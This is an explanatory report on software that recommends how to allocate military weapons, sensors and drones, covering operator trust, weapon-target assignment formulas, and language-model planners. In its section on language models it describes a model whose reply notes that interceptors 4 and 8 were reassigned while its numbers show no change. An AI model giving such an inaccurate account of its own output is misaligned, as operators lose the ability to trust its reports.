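# Decision aids for allocating military assets, and how far operators should trust their recommendations

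## What these decision aids do and what it means to trust them correctly

A decision aid for allocating military assets is software that recommends which aircraft, drones, ships, sensors or interceptors should do which task. The recommendation goes to an operator, who can accept, change or reject it. In air defence, the operator may have only seconds to decide. For example, suppose two missiles are coming in and the operator has three interceptors left. The aid recommends two interceptors for the faster missile and one for the slower, and the operator must accept that split or order another before either missile is too close to stop.

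An anti-ship missile at Mach 2 covers about 700 metres each second, so a crew has some 15 seconds to choose and carry out a response to one launched from five nautical miles away (Laird, 2016, *Heterogeneous Defensive Naval Weapon Assignment to Swarming Threats in Real-Time*). Larger attacks also create too many options to compare by hand. One of Laird's test scenarios has 13 targets and four weapon systems; if each target is assigned one system, there are 4^13, or about 67 million, possible assignments. Laird's program returned a recommendation for a scenario of that size in two to three seconds on an ordinary laptop. However, the program was given the identity of each target and did not check it. If one of the 13 is a neutral ship, even the best assignment of weapons is a mistake. For that reason, Laird would keep a person responsible for final approval in most waters, where peaceful traffic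 mixes with possible attackers.

### What the aids recommend, and to whom

The best-documented aids assign weapons. *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007) describes software that ranks the aircraft in view by the danger they pose, then matches weapons to them. The ranking depends partly on capability, which is fairly easy to judge from an aircraft's weapons, numbers and distance. It also depends on intent, which the software has to infer from signs such as speed, heading, altitude and radar emissions, so the weapon assignments rest partly on a guess about what a pilot means to do.

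In ground-based air defence, the user of such an aid is typically a fire control officer, as in *A tri-objective, dynamic weapon assignment model for surface-based air defence* (Lötter and van Vuuren, 2016). According to Roux and van Vuuren, South African doctrine requires that officer to send the engagement order manually before a weapon engages. The aid proposed in *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, an Australian defence study, would leave more of the thinking to the operator, who would weigh the options it supplies alongside his or her own ranking of the threats.

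Sensor-tasking aids propose which radar, drone camera or satellite should watch which place, and when. A poor choice means a missed observation, and the operator may never learn what the sensor would have seen. Routing aids propose which drone should fly to which point and by what path, often to one person who supervises several vehicles. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* (Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan) illustrates how many vehicles one person can supervise with a simulation in which operators oversaw 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk cruise missiles. With 16, operators' performance and awareness of the situation fell significantly, even though they weren't steering the missiles by hand. An operator supervising that many vehicles has little attention to spare for checking any single recommendation.

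The broadest aids generate courses of action, plans that state which assets do what, and in which order, to meet a commander's aim. A plan for a bomber may combine its route with the surveillance, refuelling and suppression of air defences that the route requires. The US Air Force tried out such aids in September 2025 in DASH 3, one of a series of experiments in Las Vegas. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, of which 48% were viable. The aids took under a minute, and 97% of the best aid's plans were viable. But this compares the best aid with human performance in general, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) notes that Air Force training does not typically cover this kind of scenario. The human role was to finish the aids'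 drafts. One participant, a first lieutenant, rated some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

Newer products are meant to do the same job. Terrill (2026), in *Defense startup's AI aims to make every munition count*, reports that Smack Technologies expects its tool to help commanders choose targets and sequence strikes over time. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, covers another tool, built on software agents, and concerns about who governs those agents. A tool's speed and ambitious goals are not evidence that it is accurate, and misplaced trust does more harm when a recommendation covers more. Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, argues that the potential consequences are greater for autonomous vehicles than for data analysis, and greater still for decision support, where a commander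 may be choosing among plans for a whole force.

### From offering options to acting unless vetoed

The same recommendation can leave the operator with a lot to do or almost nothing. Roux and van Vuuren describe this range with a five-step scale from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. The table shows how the scale applies to the three interceptors.

| Mode | What the software does | What the operator does | If the operator does nothing |
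|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Leaves the choice to the operator | Works out a split and orders it | No launch |
| Advisory | Suggests several splits | Picks one of them, or another, and orders it | No launch |
| Consent | Recommends one split and carries it out on approval | Approves or refuses | No launch |
| Veto | Selects a split and carries it out unless stopped | May stop it | Launch |
| Fully automatic | Selects a split and carries it out | Nothing | Launch |

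Decision aids in the sense used here occupy the three middle rows. The step from consent to veto matters most because the launch then goes ahead if the operator is distracted or undecided, whereas in consent mode it would not. The US Patriot air-defence system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003, has both modes. Cummings and colleagues put the time for a veto at about 15 seconds, which they judge too short to sort out false targets or to establish by other means whether an aircraft is friendly. An operator who has no time to find a reason for a veto has less control than the table suggests.

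Scales of this sort go back to 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels between human and computer control. Sheridan had already suggested in 1975 that trust might govern how people deal with automation, as it governs how they deal with each other, and laboratory studies of the idea began in the late 1980s. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley classified the ways people use automation badly. The US Army adopted their terms in *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), and a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See gave the account of appropriate trust that most later work starts from. Lee and Erin Chiou returned to the subject in *Trusting Automation* (Chiou and Lee, 2023), which covers more capable automation.

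### Trust, reliance and two kinds of confidence

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. Reliance is the action that can follow from trust. In the interceptor case, the operator trusts the aid to the extent that they expect its proposed split to work, and relies on it by letting the split go ahead. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the aid shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow.

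Circumstances often prevent an operator's reliance on an aid from matching their trust in it. An operator may trust an aid and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, which is one of Lee and See's examples of trust without reliance. An operator may also rely on an aid without trusting it. For example, someone who doubts the two-and-one split but has five seconds left and no better idea will probably accept it.

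How much operators rely on an aid also depends on their self-confidence, meaning their belief in their own ability to do the task without it. Suppose two operators trust an aid equally, both expecting it to be right eight times in ten. One expects to be right nine times in ten alone and overrides the aid, while the other expects to be right six times in ten and follows it. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, describes other influences on how much people depend on an aid that is always present, including its accuracy, the difficulty of the task and the operator's past experience with the aid.

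Machine confidence is the aid's own estimate, given as a probability, score or label, of how likely its recommendation is to be right. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a Pentagon request for software that would turn radar, video and satellite data into "confidence-scored alerts" within five seconds. The alerts are meant for analysts who make the decision, people who only supervise, and fully automated processes. A score of 70% has different consequences in each setting, because an analyst can look for more evidence, while an automated process needs a threshold that somebody set beforehand.

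Researchers do not always separate trust from reliance when they measure them. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, list questionnaires, brain recordings and a user's willingness to act on the system's advice as measures of trust, but in Lee and See's terms the last of these measures reliance. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both trust and reliance, which they call dependence, and found that the correlation across people was on average quite low. People who report more trust in an aid therefore do not necessarily rely on it more. A presentation published by the National Academies gave a rule for testing that trust is easy to measure but should not be treated as a stand-in for use. A survey showing that operators trust a new aid is thus weak evidence of how they will use it.

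### Trust that matches the aid

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A machine's stated confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 in 100 of the recommendations it marks as 80% likely to be right turn out right. Lee and See call an operator's trust well calibrated if it matches what the aid can do. Overtrust exceeds the aid's capabilities, and undertrust, which they call distrust, falls short of them. The right level of trust therefore depends on how good the aid is. Strong trust in a poor aid is dangerous, so a training course or screen design that simply raises trust may do harm.

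Parasuraman and Riley name the behaviors that go with these attitudes. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads people to monitor or decide badly. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Their fourth term, abuse, applies to designers and managers who automate a function without regard to its effect on human performance and leave the operator whatever is left over. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of disuse comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Dzindolet and colleagues note that research has often found both misuse and disuse.

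False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignored how rare the target event was. Suppose a hypothetical aid flags 99% of hostile aircraft and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one aircraft in a thousand is hostile. Out of 100,000 aircraft, it will flag 99 of the 100 hostile ones and 999 of the harmless ones. About ten in eleven alarms are then false despite the aid's low error rates, so an operator who starts to ignore it is responding to real experience of false alarms.

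Automation bias and algorithm aversion are errors in particular decisions. Automation bias takes two forms. An error of commission is following a wrong recommendation, such as sending two interceptors at a decoy because the aid proposed it. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* stresses that people may do this even when contradictory evidence is available. An error of omission is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, such as a third missile that never appeared on the threat list. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's recommendation that was better than the person's own judgement.

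### Knowing which recommendation to doubt

An operator can trust an aid the right amount on average and still use it poorly. If an aid is right in 80 of 100 recommendations, two operators who know this might each accept 80 and reject 20. The first cannot tell which recommendations are bad and rejects 20 at random, which on average means rejecting 16 good ones and accepting 16 bad ones. The second rejects exactly the 20 bad ones. A questionnaire would show the same trust in both operators, and a count of acceptances would show the same reliance. Evaluators can tell the two apart only by checking each decision against the quality of the recommendation.

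Lee and See describe this finer match using two concepts, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely an operator's trust varies with the aid's capability; it is poor when the aid's performance varies widely but the operator's trust barely changes. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the aid or a particular moment. An operator with high functional specificity might trust the software to match interceptors to missiles but not to infer what a pilot intends. With high temporal specificity, an operator's trust changes as the aid's performance does, for example dropping when jamming corrupts the radar data and recovering when the jamming stops.

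Both are hard to achieve when the software changes quickly. In DASH 2, the experiment before the one on courses of action, one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. An operator who had learned to doubt three recommendations in ten would doubt far too many after such an update, even though the screen might look the same.

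## How an aid works out who should do what

In the opening example, the aid recommends two interceptors for the faster missile and one for the slower. This split solves a small case of the weapon-target assignment problem, which is how to divide a limited stock of weapons so that the threats that get through do as little harm as possible. Researchers have worked on the problem since the 1950s. A case with three interceptors is enough to show what a recommendation depends on.

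### The formula and the opening example

Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, write the problem in this form:

minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ Wᵢ for each weapon type i, where every xᵢⱼ is a whole number, zero or more.

The index j identifies the threat and i the type of weapon. Vⱼ is the value of threat j, which in defence means the harm it will do if it survives. The probability that one weapon of type i destroys threat j is pᵢⱼ, so the threat's chance of surviving that weapon is 1 − pᵢⱼ. The software chooses xᵢⱼ, the number of weapons of type i to send against threat j, from a stock of Wᵢ. Π multiplies the survival chances for all the weapons sent at one threat, and Σ in the first line adds the results across threats. The total is the expected loss, which is the average harm over many repetitions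 of the same engagement.

Suppose the faster missile has a value of 10 and the slower a value of 6, and each of the three interceptors has a 0.7 chance of stopping either. If two interceptors are assigned to the faster missile and one to the slower, the faster has a 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 chance of surviving and the slower has a 0.3 chance. The expected loss is 10 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.7. The table gives the expected loss for every split of the interceptors, first with these values and then with the values swapped.

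| Interceptors for faster and slower missile | Expected loss if the values are 10 and 6 | Expected loss if the values are 6 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 6.27 | 10.16 |
| 2 and 1 | 2.70 | 3.54 |
| 1 and 2 | 3.54 | 2.70 |
| 0 and 3 | 10.16 | 6.27 |

The aid recommends 2–1 because no other split has a lower expected loss. Suppose, though, that the aid has misidentified the missiles, and the slower one carries the heavier warhead. The last column then holds the true figures. The recommended 2–1 split has an expected loss of 3.54, while 1–2 would have reduced it to 2.7. The aid's arithmetic is correct, but it used the wrong identifications. The operator can't detect the error from the score, because the screen still shows 2.7 for the recommended split.

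Some wrong inputs don't change the recommended plan. With equal success probabilities, 2–1 remains the best split as long as the faster missile is worth more than the slower one and less than about 11 times as much. An aid that rated the faster missile at 20 instead of 10 would show the wrong score but still recommend the right plan. Errors in the success probabilities also change the plan only if they are large enough. If an interceptor actually stops the faster missile nine times in ten, sending a second one at it adds little, and 1–2 becomes the better split, with an expected loss of 1.54 against 1.9 for 2–1. Operators therefore benefit more from knowing how far an input would have to move to change the plan than from knowing how accurate the input is in general.

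The multiplication also assumes that each engagement succeeds or fails independently of the others, an assumption Hosein and Athans (1990) state explicitly in *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I*. It is violated when the same jamming causes two interceptors to miss. In the extreme case where they always succeed or fail together, the second adds nothing, and the true expected loss of the 2–1 split is 4.8.

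The values come from threat evaluation. Each Vⱼ is a single number, so the basic formula does not show any doubt at that step about an aircraft's identity or its pilot's intent.

### Why large cases are hard

An aid can list every split of three interceptors, but with 400 threats and 400 different interceptors, the number of possible assignments has more than 1,000 digits. Standard methods can still find the best plan quickly if each threat may receive at most one weapon, because the scores then add up. The problem becomes hard when different weapons can combine against the same threat, since the benefit of one weapon then depends on which others are used with it.

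Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the general problem is NP-complete. Nobody has found an exact method for any NP-complete problem that is guaranteed to stay fast as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Such a method for one of these problems would yield a fast method for all of them. The proof concerns the worst case, so particular large cases may still be easy to solve.

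The simplest method is a greedy rule, which assigns one weapon at a time to the threat where it most reduces the expected loss. In the opening example, the first interceptor saves 7 against the faster missile and 4.2 against the slower, so it goes to the faster. The second would save only 2.1 more against the faster missile but 4.2 against the slower, so it goes to the slower. The third saves 2.1 against the faster missile and 1.26 against the slower, so it goes to the faster, and the final split is two interceptors for the faster missile and one for the slower. Hosein and Athans prove that this rule finds the best plan when a weapon's chance of success depends only on the threat, as it does when all the interceptors are identical.

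With mixed weapons, the greedy rule can produce a much worse assignment than the best one. Suppose one interceptor stops the faster of two missiles with probability 0.9 and the slower with 0.8, while a weaker interceptor stops the faster with probability 0.8 and the slower with 0.1. The rule first assigns the better interceptor to the faster missile, where it saves most. It then assigns the weaker one to the same missile, because that interceptor is nearly useless against the slower one, and the expected loss is 6.2. Assigning the better interceptor to the slower missile and the weaker one to the faster reduces the expected loss to 3.2. Greedy rules are still attractive because they are fast and need little coordination. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) presents one for weapons that work out the assignment among themselves with limited communication.

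### Exact methods, search methods and learned rules

Exact methods avoid checking every plan by ruling out whole groups at once. One such method, branch and bound, divides the plans into groups, such as those that send the first interceptor at the faster missile and those that don't. For each group, it solves an easier problem in which weapons may be split into fractions. The expected loss in that solution is a floor for every real plan in the group. If the solver has already found a plan with an expected loss at or below the floor, it can discard the group without checking the plans in it. When the search finishes, the solver has proved that its plan is the best. If it has to stop early, the floors of the remaining groups show how much better any other plan could be.

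In 2003, according to Ahuja and colleagues, no existing exact method could handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets, but their new one solved cases with 80 of each. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) reports exact solutions in seconds for problems that used to take hours, and its method handles 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop. The method works with patterns, which are sets of weapons assigned to a single threat. The solver can calculate each pattern's expected loss beforehand, which removes the product from the problem and leaves only sums. There are too many patterns to list, so the solver starts with a few and adds another only when it could lower the total expected loss.

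In *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets and produced a plan in about three minutes. A smaller case, with 7,500 weapons and 5,000 targets, took more than 19 minutes, so solving time depends on the ratio of weapons to targets as well as on size. One shortcut they describe rounds up the last few fractional choices, which usually gives a plan very close to the best one but without proof that it is optimal.

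Many designers still use metaheuristics, general search procedures that improve a plan by trial and error. A genetic algorithm, for example, keeps a pool of plans, combines the better ones and alters some at random. Heuristics have long been a practical way to handle hard problems. *Algorithm Suite for SDI MidCourse Weapons Allocation* (1987) gave a proposed US missile-defence system a set of them to choose from because the problem is NP-complete. Metaheuristics work well with awkward extra conditions, but they do not normally show how far a plan is from the best one. Ahuja and colleagues pointed out that nobody could tell how good the heuristic plans were without exact methods.

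With a learned policy, most of the computing happens before the engagement. The software plays through many simulated attacks and adjusts its rule for choosing until the results improve. In use, it only has to apply the rule. The idea is old, and Callero described a rule for allocating defence missiles that improved with simulated experience in a Stanford research memo. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) reports that a learned policy cut average damage by 21.94% compared with a conventional heuristic, over 100 simulated episodes with each of five random seeds. The policy learned ten times faster after its designers blocked invalid choices, such as firing at a drone already destroyed. But beating one heuristic does not show how close the policy came to the best possible defence, and a simulated swarm tests it only against tactics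 the simulation's designers thought of.

For the basic problem, exact solvers now handle hundreds of threats in about a second, so limited computing power is no longer the main reason for a poor recommendation. An operator facing that problem has more reason to doubt the inputs and the choice of objective than the solver.

### When the outcome of one round informs the next

The formula above describes a single salvo. In the dynamic version, called shoot-look-shoot, the defender fires some weapons, observes which threats survive and then assigns the rest. If there is time for two rounds in the opening example, the operator can send one interceptor at each missile and hold the third. The operator then fires the third at whichever missile survives, or at the faster one if both do. The expected loss falls from 2.7 to about 1.8, and in 49% of cases the first two interceptors destroy both missiles,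 leaving the third unused.

Finding the best dynamic plan is much harder, because the exact method requires evaluating every combination of threats that might survive each round. There are about a million combinations for 20 threats and more than 10^24 for 80. Pytlak and colleagues reduce the computation by planning all the remaining rounds from the current situation, carrying out only the first, then observing the result and planning again. They compared this method with a single salvo in three-round simulations. With 400 weapons against 400 targets, observing between rounds cut the total value of the surviving targets roughly in half, from 2,458 to about 1,300, although about 40 targets survived either way. The value fell because weapons no longer needed for destroyed targets could be used on other high-value ones. With 20 weapons against 80 targets there was no gain, because hardly any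 weapons were ever surplus.

These simulations gave the software a correct list of the surviving threats after every round, and no new threats appeared. In a real engagement, a false report of a kill would lead the aid to assign no more weapons to a missile that was still flying.

The best dynamic plan also depends on what the commander wants. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, studied a defender with a fixed number of shots per round and three possible aims: to clear all threats as soon as possible, to maximise the chance of clearing them all by a deadline, or to waste as few shots as possible before the deadline. A greedy rule based on the chance of stopping every threat suits the first two aims, and a different greedy rule suits the third. They also tested the simplest rule, which spreads fire evenly over the surviving threats regardless of how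 hard each is to stop. This rule is optimal for all three aims when the threats are equally hard to stop, and they recommend it when the difficulty is unknown. If the estimates of difficulty are poor, a sophisticated optimiser may therefore offer little over a rule that an operator could apply unaided.

### How drone routing differs

Assigning drones to tasks looks similar on the screen to assigning weapons to threats, and some of the same mathematics applies. In *Large-scale Task/Target Assignment for UAV Fleets*, Karaman and Inalhan use a method related to the pattern method to divide tasks among a fleet of drones, which share the work of computing the plan. In routing problems, a pattern is typically one vehicle's whole route instead of a set of weapons for one threat.

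An interceptor can be used only once, but a drone starts each task where it finished the last, so the order of its tasks matters. Suppose a drone has to photograph a bridge 20 minutes to the east and a depot 10 minutes to the west. If it goes to the bridge first, it arrives at minute 20 and reaches the depot at minute 50. If it goes to the depot first, it reaches the bridge only at minute 40. If a convoy will cross the bridge at minute 30, only the first order gets the drone there in time. Assigning drones therefore depends largely on travel times, fuel and time windows, much as assigning weapons depends on success probabilities, and an early delay pushes back every later stop.

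A routing error is usually easier to correct than an error in assigning interceptors, because the operator can redirect a drone in flight but cannot recover an interceptor once it has been fired. But because drones can be redirected, software that recalculates the plan every few seconds may send a drone towards one site, then another, then back, in response to small changes in the data. Designers can counter this by adding a penalty for each switch, but this also makes the aid slower to respond when a switch is justified.

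### Language models that write courses of action

An optimiser needs the aim written as a formula and the options as a list. Commanders usually state their intent in words, and much of a staff's work is to turn those words into tasks for particular units. Language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, can attempt to do this directly.

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an early aid based on a language model, built at the US Army Research Laboratory. The model's standing instructions contain its role as a commander's assistant, short extracts from military doctrine and two permitted commands. One command sends a unit to a point on the map, fighting any enemy it meets on the way, and the other sends it to attack a particular enemy unit. The commander then supplies the mission in plain text, a description of the terrain, and a table listing the identifier, type, side and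 position of every unit. Within seconds the model returns a named plan with a short explanation of the strategy and one command for each friendly unit. The software draws the plan on a map, and the commander can ask for changes in ordinary language.

Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a military version of the computer game *StarCraft II*, in which a task force had to cross a river and seize an objective. They generated five plans for each version of the system and ran each plan ten times. Even without human feedback, the plans scored higher on average than those of earlier systems trained by reinforcement learning. After two rounds of feedback, the best version's mean score was 3.4% below that of a human expert. The feedback was the same scripted text each time, so the test shows that the model can follow corrections but not whether commanders would know which ones to give.

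The plans also led to more friendly losses than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this is because their system gave each unit a single order at the start, while the human expert and the earlier systems could issue new orders throughout. The game is nearly deterministic, so most of the variation in results came from the model writing different plans for the same mission. An operator who asks such an aid twice about the same situation may get two different recommendations.

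In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) had a language model solve the assignment problem directly. The model received tables of distances, closing speeds, threat levels and asset priorities for ten interceptors and ten targets, and returned a row of numbers matching each interceptor to a target. Each query took one to two seconds. In the simulated scenario, the defence stopped all ten targets, and classical methods performed about as well.

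That is weak evidence of skill at assignment. In the main procedure, a conventional optimiser supplied the first assignment, and the model was told to keep the previous one unless a change was clearly better, so it could have done well by copying. The paper's sample reply repeats the previous row of numbers exactly, yet it has a note that interceptors 4 and 8 have been reassigned, so anyone who read only the note would misunderstand the plan.

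The surrounding software checks the format of each reply, prompts the model again if the reply is malformed, and switches to a conventional solver after repeated failures. These checks can detect a missing bracket but not a bad choice of target. They may also hide errors, because the software changes any out-of-range target number to the nearest valid one. If the model returned "target 12" when only ten targets existed, the software would send the interceptor to target 10 for no tactical reason.

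### How their errors differ from an optimiser's

An optimiser keeps to the limits written into it, so it won't assign a fourth interceptor from a stock of three. An exact solver given the same inputs will return a plan with the same score. A bad plan usually comes from a wrong number or from something the formula omits, and an analyst can change the suspect input and run the optimiser again.

A language model can produce plans that break the limits it was given. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) found that 58.3% of failed plans for formal planning problems broke a rule of the problem in their first action. Failed plans that did obey the rules rarely made progress towards the goal. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026), which concerns computer security, defines a hallucinated action as one that does not contribute to completing the task,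 such as patching a vulnerability that does not exist. The military equivalent might be an order to suppress an air-defence site that nobody has reported. Such an order can look sensible in a written plan, so the operator has to check it against the data.

Language models improve quickly, so these error rates may not hold for newer ones. But newer models will probably still lack a built-in guarantee that their plans respect stock limits, because they work by predicting text. Designers therefore add an outside check. *IFPV* (2026) has several language-model agents draft a plan from the commander's intent, then runs the plan against a simulated opponent and measures the result. This can expose orders that units cannot carry out and plans that fail against an opponent, but only to the extent that the simulation resembles the real battlefield.

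Alternatively, the language model could turn the commander's words into values and limits, and an optimiser could do the allocation. The plan would then stay within the stock of weapons. But if the model misread "protect the port" and raised the value of the wrong missiles, the optimiser would receive wrong values, as with the swapped values in the opening example.

### What the score leaves out

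A commander can have good reason to refuse a plan that is optimal under the aid's formula. The basic formula assigns no cost to using interceptors, so the optimal plan fires all of them whenever doing so reduces the expected loss at all. Pytlak and colleagues note that their model fires every available weapon in every engagement, and suggest adding the cost of each weapon. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) includes such a cost. In the opening example, the third interceptor reduces the expected loss by 2.1, so an aid that set the cost of an interceptor above 2.1 would hold it back, which may be wiser if a second attack is likely.

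Norkin also lets a commander set a minimum chance of stopping a particular threat. If the slower missile is heading for a hospital and the commander wants at least a 90% chance of stopping it, one interceptor is not enough. The plan must then assign it two (1–2), even if another plan has a lower expected loss. A third variant maximises the chance of stopping every threat. By that measure, 2–1 and 1–2 are exactly equal at 63.7%, although the original formula gives them clearly different scores.

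Hosein and Athans show that the best plan also depends on whether the formula assigns values to the missiles or to the assets they are aimed at. If the missiles have the values, the aid tries to destroy as many dangerous ones as it can. If the assets have them, the best plan may leave some assets undefended to protect others properly. In one of their illustrations, ten missiles head for a single asset. Each interceptor stops its missile with probability 0.8, and each missile that gets through destroys the asset with probability 0.9. By their formula, one interceptor per missile gives the asset only a 14% chance of survival, while two per missile raise it to 69%, so defending the asset with too few interceptors wastes most of them. The asset-based plan requires the aid to know where each missile is going, which it may not know.

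Some considerations are hard to express as a score. *WARBENCH* (2026) criticises tests of language models in military planning for relying mainly on tactical success and leaving out legal and ethical limits. It also warns that rewarding enemy casualties or captured ground can favour plans of attrition. The *COA-GPT* experiment added ten points for each enemy unit destroyed and subtracted ten for each friendly unit lost, so trading units one for one did not change a plan's score, though few commanders would be indifferent to that trade.

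### How a ranked list hides a near-tie

Aids often list several plans in order of score. Suppose the two missiles have values of 10 and 9.9. The 2–1 split has an expected loss of 3.87, the 1–2 split 3.89 and the 3–0 split 10.17. If the list shows only ranks, the operator cannot see that the first two plans are almost tied and the third is far worse. The first two would change places if the second missile's value were 10.1, and no threat-evaluation software estimates intent precisely enough to distinguish 9.9 from 10.1.

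Competing plans score much closer together in large problems. For a case with 400 weapons and 400 targets, two of the solvers that Pytlak and colleagues compared returned plans with expected surviving values of 2,473.21 and 2,473.16. When they simulated a single salvo in the same case 200 times, the outcomes had a standard deviation of 389, more than 7,000 times the gap between the two plans. A commander could therefore never observe that one plan was better than the other.

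Plans with nearly equal scores can still differ in ways that matter to the operator. In the example with values of 10 and 9.9, the 2–1 split leaves the faster missile a 9% chance of getting through and the slower one 30%, and the 1–2 split reverses those risks. An operator who knows that the slower missile is heading for a crowded harbour has a good reason to choose the 1–2 split, which raises the expected loss only slightly. The aid could make that choice visible by printing the scores beside the ranks, along with how much each missile's value would have to change to reverse the order.

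## When following the recommendation pays, and how to measure it

An operator can follow a recommendation or reject it, and the recommendation can be right or wrong, so each decision has one of four outcomes. The table shows these outcomes for the two operators described earlier, who each accept 80 of 100 recommendations from an aid that is right in 80 of the 100.

| Outcome | Usual name | Operator who rejects at random | Operator who rejects only bad advice |
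|---|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | Correct reliance | 64 | 80 |
| Follows wrong advice | Over-reliance | 16 | 0 |
| Rejects right advice | Under-reliance | 16 | 0 |
| Rejects wrong advice | Correct self-reliance | 4 | 20 |

If each decision has only two options, such as engaging an aircraft or holding fire, rejecting wrong advice always means choosing correctly. Out of 100 decisions, the operator who rejects at random is right 68 times and the one who rejects only wrong advice is right every time, although both accept 80% of the recommendations. An operator who accepted everything would be right 80 times. Rejecting at random is therefore worse than not checking at all, and an acceptance rate equal to the aid's accuracy is not a sensible goal in itself.

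*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the same point with an aid that is right 66.7% of the time and a person who follows it 66.7% of the time. Their joint accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. This range is widest when the two percentages are equal, so the agreement rate is least informative about joint accuracy when it appears to match the aid's accuracy best.

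Allocation decisions usually have more than two options, so an operator who rightly rejects a bad split of interceptors may order a worse one. Classifying decisions as right or wrong also leaves out how much is lost through an error. An operator who chooses the second-ranked plan in a near-tie has rejected right advice but lost almost nothing. For this reason, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that researchers should measure reliance errors by the resulting loss in payoff.

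### When it pays to be selective

In a hypothetical example, radar tracks are clear in 70% of cases and degraded by jamming in the other 30%. The aid is right in 95% of the clear cases and 60% of the jammed ones, while the operator alone is right in 75% of both. Always following the aid gives an accuracy of 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 60 = 84.5%. Following it only when tracks are clear gives 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 75 = 89%. The last column of the table shows the results if jamming also reduces the operator's accuracy to 60%.

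| Operator's rule | Operator 75% right on jammed tracks | Operator 60% right on jammed tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Never follow the aid | 75% | 70.5% |
| Always follow the aid | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Follow only on clear tracks | 89% | 84.5% |

All of the gain from selective reliance comes from the jammed tracks, where the operator was better than the aid. If the operator is no better than the aid on those tracks, the gain disappears and the time spent on them is wasted. Training that raised the operator's accuracy on clear tracks from 75% to 90% would not help a selective operator, because the aid would still be better on those tracks.

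The operator can therefore add to the aid's accuracy only if the two fail on different cases, which equal accuracy doesn't guarantee. If each is right on 60% of jammed tracks and they fail on the same ones, the operator can add nothing. If they fail independently, at least one of them is right on 84% of those tracks, but the operator benefits only by recognizing which one is right when they disagree.

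People and AI systems often get the same cases wrong. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and the risk of re-arrest. They compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately and, if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but against it only 47% of the time when it was wrong, so the cases the AI got wrong tended to be hard for people too.

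The tie-break procedure still beat ordinary advice by about 4.5 percentage points on average, mainly because the AI was right in 77% of cases. But it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and an air-defence crew may not have time to consult one.

People who received the advice directly changed their minds too rarely. They adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the disagreements where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of those where it was wrong. The AI was right in 21 of every 34 disagreements, so always switching would have given them 21 right answers instead of the 17 or 18 they got.

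Berger and colleagues also give a formula for the accuracy of a person with an adviser when the two fail independently:

accuracy = pₕpₐ + pₕ(1 − pₐ)(1 − F) + (1 − pₕ)pₐH

Here pₕ and pₐ are the accuracies of the person and the adviser, H is the rate at which the person adopts opposing advice that is right, and F is the same rate for opposing advice that is wrong. With the operator at 75%, the aid at 84.5%, H at 0.34 and F at 0.20, the resulting accuracy is about 80%. An operator who behaved like these participants would do better with the aid than without it, but worse than by always following it.

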